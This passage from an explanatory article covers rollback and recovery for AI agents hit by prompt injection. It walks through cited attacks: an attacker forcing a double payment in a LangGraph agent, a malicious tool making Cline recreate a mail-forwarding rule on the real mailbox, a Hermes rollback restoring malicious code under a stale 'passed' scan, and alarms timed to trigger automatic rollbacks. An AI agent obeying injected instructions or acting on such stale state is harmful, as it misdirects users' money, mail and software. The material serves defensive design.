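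The most useful checkpoint is one from just before the agent reads outside content. LangGraph saves its state after each step of a workflow, so it would often have one. CrewAI by default saves only when a task finishes. Hermes saves just before the agent changes a file, which in the invoice episode would be after the agent had read the third email. Restoring such a checkpoint can still leave the injection in the agent's context, so the runtime needs to record which outside content each checkpoint includes.

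### Paying twice and reusing old permissions

Wu and colleagues show that a rollback can be dangerous even when the software restores exactly what it saved. One of their attacks targeted a LangGraph agent that pays invoices. The user approves a payment, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint. The agent then pays and asks an outside service for the receipt. The attacker controls that service and returns an error, so the step never finishes and LangGraph never records the payment. When the agent resumes from the checkpoint, it finds an approved invoice that appears unpaid and pays it again.

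The same could happen to the invoice agent if the monitor raised its alarm one step after the caterer's payment. An attacker who knew that alarms led to automatic rollbacks might deliberately trigger an alarm at that moment.

A rerun can go wrong whether the agent records a payment before or after making it. If the agent pays first and fails before recording the payment, a rerun may pay twice. If it records the payment first and fails before paying, a rerun may never pay. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the two steps. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

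A payment service can recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice if every request carries an identifier that stays the same across reruns. A permanent log of outside effects also helps, but only if the rollback does not alter it. The invoice agent's log should include the message at step four, in an entry that the new run can read without seeing the attacker's words.

Rollback can also apply a permission to the wrong thing. In an attack on Cline, the user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. The agent created the rule and then switched to the user's real mailbox for a harmless check. A malicious tool caused an error, and the user restored the agent's task history to a point before it created the rule. The mail service was not part of the checkpoint and still had the real mailbox selected, so the agent created the rule again there.

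Time alone can make a saved permission invalid. Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkpoint that includes a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. If an employee on the list leaves the company before the rollback, the restored agent may still send that person the next document. A runtime that restores an old state should therefore check that the saved permissions, recipients and approvals are still valid.

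A rollback can also make a safety check out of date. In an attack on Hermes, the agent removed malicious code from a software project, scanned the project and recorded that it had passed. A rollback then restored the old files, including the malicious code, but the agent kept the record of the scan and released the project as safe. In the invoice agent's case, a rollback will erase the monitor's finding that the third email is hostile if the runtime stores that finding only in the agent's state.

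Repeated rollbacks can also help an attacker, because if the operator doesn't find and remove the injected line, each rerun gives the attacker another try. If the model obeys the line in 10% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

To find out how common such problems are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for five kinds of failure.

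| What went wrong after the rollback | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out state that the agent needed | 67.2% |
| The restored parts came from inconsistent points in the episode | 28.2% |
| The restored state no longer matched the outside world | 11.4% |
| The rerun took a different path that mattered to the outcome | 67.7% |
| The agent had forgotten an effect outside the checkpoint | 2.3% |

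Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its result, so these figures include many ordinary errors and are not attack success rates. But they also built attacks from 30 sampled failures, and all 30 worked. The last figure is low partly because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services. An agent that sends emails and pays bills would run into this problem more often. E2B, which saves the whole sandbox, avoided the first two kinds of failure but was still exposed to the others.

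In about two-thirds of runs, repeating the same work from the same state led to a different outcome at least once in three attempts. An operator who reruns the invoice episode should therefore check the new result, even if the cleaning was perfect.

### Cleaning up long-term memory

Suppose the monitor had missed the attack and someone found the false payment rule a month later. By then the agent might have read the note containing the rule many times and copied the rule into summaries and other notes. Restoring the memory from a copy made before the attack would remove the rule, but it would also remove everything useful the agent had saved since. A selective repair like Retro's would need a record of which notes and actions depended on the rule.

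Few systems support rollback. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent memory and related state. Only 27 exposed any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving information. The figure of 27 overstates what is available because it combines three abilities: restoring a stored fact, correcting a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect outside the agent. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest.

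Part of the reason is that the agent has to prepare for a rollback when it acts, by linking each action to the stored records that justified it. Someone who later discovers a bad record can then find the actions it led to. If the invoice agent saved its message without a link to the note or the email, nobody could reliably add the link afterwards.

Ordinary deletion isn't enough, because it often misses copies of a record. Some memory systems give old records less weight instead of deleting them, so the right query can still retrieve them.

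It is also harder to show that a repair worked than to show that an attack did. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a single successful run is enough to demonstrate an attack, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the bad information could become active again. Their review of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing what had been derived from bad stored information, or on what happens when the agent resumes learning. For the false payment rule, a fair test would let the repaired agent handle several more invoices and update its memory along the way.

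### Holding back what nobody can undo

Rollback works best on actions that have not yet left the system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists rollback as one of six ways to intervene in an agent's work, along with others such as pausing the agent or deferring an action until a condition is met. AgentSentry also holds back a suspicious action until it finishes its reruns.

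In the invoice episode, the runtime could let the agent read, plan and save notes freely but hold outgoing messages and payments in a queue until a check had finished. If the check found the injection while the message from step four was still in the queue, the operator could cancel the message, restore the memory file and rerun the agent, and nothing outside the system would need correcting. AgentSentry's checks added about 21 seconds to an average unattacked task in the tests on Qwen3-Max. Few people would notice that delay in paying a caterer's bill, but it would be more disruptive for an agent that has to hold a live conversation or needs the reply to one message before it can write the next.
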